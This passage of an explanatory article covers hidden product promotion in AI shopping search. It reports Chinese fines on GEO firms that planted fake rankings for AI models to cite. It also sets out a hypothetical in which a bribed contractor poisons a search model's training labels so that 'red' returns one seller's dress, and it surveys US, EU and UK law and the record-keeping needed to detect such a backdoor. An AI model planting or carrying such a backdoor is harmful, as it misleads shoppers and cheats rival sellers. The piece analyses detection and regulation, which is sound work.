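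The test didn't establish why the shops appeared. Some of their owners may have written pages for AI assistants, but a fake shop can also rank well in an ordinary web search, and the assistant may fail to detect that it is fake. The problem was worse for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites. If a small brand has no site in the shopper's country, a fraudulent site with the brand's name could be the closest match without any special effort.

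An assistant can also misjudge an offer it is shown directly. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine AI models on 6,156 simulated shopping trips that included an obviously fake deal. The models bought it 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. To show that a campaign was behind the shops in Podqi's test, someone would have to trace the pages each assistant read and find out who published them and why.

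## Laws and penalties for hidden product promotion

Regulators have begun to fine companies that plant fake rankings for AI models to find. The cases so far concern false advertising, not tampering with a model. If a seller bribed someone to put a backdoor in a shop's search engine, existing law would cover most of the wrongdoing, but someone would have to find the backdoor and prove who was responsible.

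### The Shenzhen fine

In October 2026, Chinese media reported that Shenzhen's market regulator had fined a small GEO provider 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). According to IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026), the company used a "GEO analysis system" to test what kind of material AI models tend to cite. It also made up industry scores and posted them on several social platforms to make the models more likely to pick up its advertising.

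The regulator called this false advertising. It relied on Article 9 of the *Anti-Unfair Competition Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2025), whose current version took effect on 15 October 2025. It also cited Article 8 of the *网络反不正当竞争暂行规定* (国家市场监督管理总局, 2024), national rules on unfair competition online.

IT之家 mentions no penalty for the provider's clients, the social platforms or the AI companies, and no finding that a model repeated the scores or that a shopper relied on them. No one accused the provider of changing a model. The regulator objected to the probing, but a ban on false advertising naturally fits only the invented scores, so a company that probed models and then published accurate material might well be acting legally.

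A Beijing case from June 2026 ended in a fine of the same size, 50,000 yuan. 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) reports that inspectors found six fake award plaques at the GEO company Baifu, which had bought them for 2,400 yuan. Baifu had also invented a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. Its contracts promised clients a top-three or top-five place in AI search results, and it placed their articles without checking whether they were true. Baifu apologised but said the case concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client.

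These fines are small compared with what the trade charges. Five jobs would cover one fine at 10,000 yuan per product mention, which is near the top of the range KrASIA reported. Chinese regulators can impose much larger fines. 卢 (2026), in *皮包公司"冒充"研究院"编造品牌榜单被罚130万元*, reported a fine of 1.3 million yuan for a shell company that posed as a research institute and made up brand rankings.

A big advantage of the false-advertising route is that a regulator doesn't necessarily have to show that an AI model cited the false ranking or that a consumer believed it, as the competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*. If a model recommends the product in one test but not in the next, that may affect the size of the penalty, but the advertising is still false.

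Proving that someone interfered with the AI service itself is harder. *中国修改反不正当竞争法，2025 年 10 月 15 日起施行*, by the lawyers 钟 and 易, summarises Article 13 of the revised law as banning the use of data, algorithms or technical means to obstruct another company's online service. 陈 and 朱 argue that a wrong answer from a model doesn't prove obstruction. They would want repeated tests over time and records of what the company published and when.

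### A contractor, a seller and a red dress

Suppose a marketplace hires a contractor to fine-tune its search model. A seller secretly pays the contractor, who relabels training examples so that searches containing "red" return the seller's dress. The dress is real and its listing is accurate. The table lists the main legal claims that could follow.

| Claim | Likely ground | What the claimant must prove |
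|---|---|---|
| Shop against contractor | Breach of contract, fraud, perhaps computer crime | The contractor changed the data on purpose and without permission |
| Shop against seller | Bribery, inducing a breach of contract | The seller paid for the promotion |
| Rival sellers against seller | Unfair competition | The backdoor cost them sales |
| Shoppers against seller or shop | Consumer-protection law | The ranking misled them and they lost money |
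| Regulator against shop | Misleading or undisclosed paid ranking | The shop presented a bought position as an ordinary result |

The shop has the strongest claim, because it had a contract with the wrongdoer and owns the evidence. Shoppers have the weakest claim, because each of them got the listed dress at the listed price. Their loss is the difference in value between that dress and the one they would otherwise have found. If that averages $2, the total loss across the 3,000 extra sales in the earlier profit example is $6,000, less than a lawsuit would cost.

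Rival sellers lose more but would struggle to prove that manipulation was responsible. A competitor whose dress slipped from first place to second sees only a drop in sales, which could have many causes.

If the shop ordered the backdoor, the shop becomes the main wrongdoer, and the contractor can say that its client approved the work.

### United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the test the FTC has used since 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a shop that labels its results "most relevant" could be making a false claim without knowing it, though the FTC would have little reason to pursue a shop that was the victim of a bribe.

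A shop that sold places in its rankings is a much better target for regulators. In 2020, the loan-comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC accused it of selling places in rankings it called objective. The same reasoning should apply whether a shop raises the paying seller's product with a line of code or by poisoning training data.

Section 5 of the FTC Act is a limited deterrent. Only the FTC can enforce it, so shoppers and rivals have to sue under other laws. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence under Section 5 alone, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of winning refunds in court.

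The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, allows fines of more than $50,000 per violation, even for a first offence. It bans fake consumer reviews, payment for reviews that must be positive (or negative), and supposedly independent review sites that a company runs to praise its own products. That covers much of the Facebook market for Amazon reviews, as well as a "ranking site" secretly run by the brand it ranks first. The rule doesn't cover the backdoor in the hypothetical, because nobody there writes a review.

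The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies more clearly to an intruder than to a contractor who was allowed to open the training data. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't "exceed authorized access" by misusing information he is allowed to obtain. But the Act separately bans intentionally causing damage without authorization, and it defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data or a program. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had sabotaged systems he was authorized to use. False labels that change what a search engine returns arguably count as damage too, although that case involved deleted files and disabled alerts, which are easier to recognise as damage.

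Secret payments to someone who owes the shop a duty of loyalty can amount to fraud or commercial bribery, so prosecutors might not need the hacking law. The Amazon bribery case ended in prison sentences without any new law on AI.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned showing search results to consumers without clearly disclosing any payment made specifically to rank a product higher. The directive lists this practice as always unfair, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the ranking changed anyone's decision.

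The disclosure rule fits a shop that sells "red" to a merchant, but it fits the bribed contractor poorly because legislators explained it in terms of direct or indirect payments to the provider of the search function. Here the provider received nothing and knew of nothing to disclose. The rule also barely applies to a shop that promotes its own brand, since no one pays. The Digital Markets Act covers that case for the largest platforms, which the EU calls gatekeepers, by banning them from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from other sellers.

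The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including systems that order search results. The requirement covers marketplaces that host other sellers, but not shops that sell only their own stock, and it exempts most small companies. A backdoor might leave a platform's explanation looking accurate. If a marketplace tells customers that it ranks dresses by how well they match the query, the poisoned model still does that, but it has learned the wrong matches for "red".

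Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess serious risks from their services, including risks to consumer protection, and consider how deliberate manipulation could add to them. They must have an independent audit every year. The European Commission can demand their data and an explanation of their algorithms, so it is one of the few outside bodies that could examine a suspicious search model without the shop's consent.

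The UK left the EU before member states had to apply the ban on undisclosed paid search results. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, bans fake reviews outright. For paid rankings, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) would have to use the Act's general bans on misleading actions and omissions. It did something similar under older law in 2019, when hotel booking sites promised to tell customers when commission affected the order of results. The CMA can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The Bribery Act 2010 would cover the payment to the contractor, since it applies to private companies as well as public officials.

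### The AI Act's clause on data poisoning

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which the Act describes as manipulation of the pre-trained components used in training.

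The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, but not shopping, so its high-risk rules don't apply to ordinary product search. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms. That addition wouldn't have covered shops, and the final Act left it out.

The clause doesn't yet apply to the listed uses either. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

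A shop could still use the Act as a model. Under the Act, makers of high-risk systems have to document where their training data came from and how they labelled it, and the systems have to keep automatic logs. An investigator of the red dress would ask for much the same records.

### Finding the backdoor and tracing it

The invented scores in Shenzhen were on public websites, but the evidence of a backdoor would be inside one company, spread across a training set and a parameter file. None of these laws gives shoppers or rivals a way to notice it.

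If the shop becomes suspicious of the dress, it will first need a record of where each training example came from, who added or relabelled it, and when. If 900 examples with "red" were relabelled to the same dress in one afternoon under one person's login, the shop has a suspect. Without the record, it may not be able to rule out a software error.

With training logs and a saved copy of each version of the model, the shop could run a proper experiment. It could train the model several times with the suspicious examples and several times with corrected ones, then run the same searches on all of them. In the Hello Kitty experiment, even partial relabelling made a difference far too large to be due to chance. A decent red dress would often come up without any backdoor, so the difference would be smaller and the shop would need more runs.

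If the backdoor came with a ready-made model, the shop would need to know who supplied the model and to have kept a digital fingerprint of the file it received. Without the fingerprint, the supplier could say that the backdoor was added later. A record of which public model the supplier started from would also help, because Khilar's comparison of parameters depends on knowing that model.

An insider may be able to edit the logs as well as the labels, so someone outside the training team has to keep the logs. Privacy law may also force a European shop to delete old search histories, though the shop could still record which employee added a batch of training data. Investigators still need bank records and messages to prove a bribe.

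陈 and 朱 likewise put record-keeping ahead of most other measures. They want merchants and GEO providers to keep records of what they published, where and when, and they would limit each party's duty to information it holds. They would normally hold a merchant mainly responsible if it orders false rankings or knowingly allows them. A provider that invents the data could not avoid liability by calling itself a technical service. An AI company would not be liable merely because its model cited a false page, but it could not claim to be neutral about things it controls, such as its training data.

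### Is existing fraud law enough?

Poisoned product search arguably needs no special law, because bribery, fraud and false advertising are illegal whatever tool the offender uses. Prosecutors in the Amazon case didn't have to explain a neural network to a jury, and they wouldn't have to in a poisoning case if they had evidence of the payments and messages. A new duty to log every training example would fall on thousands of honest shops, although nobody has yet documented a backdoor at any shop. 陈 and 朱 also reject the complaint that China has no law for such conduct, but they think existing rules are hard to apply when every statement is roughly true and only the selection misleads.

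This argument is mostly right for the bribed contractor. The shop is a victim with a motive to investigate, and its lawyers can choose from many laws. It may lack evidence, but it can fix that itself by keeping better records and contractually requiring its suppliers to do the same.

The argument is much weaker for a shop that planted the backdoor itself or sold it to a merchant. Fraud cases usually start with a complaint from a victim, but here the shoppers and rival sellers don't know that anything happened. Only the shop has the training records, and it has a strong reason not to keep them because they could be used against it. A duty to retain records and show them to a regulator on request would help most against such a shop. It would make sense to limit this duty to large marketplaces, where a false link to one common word can affect millions of searches.
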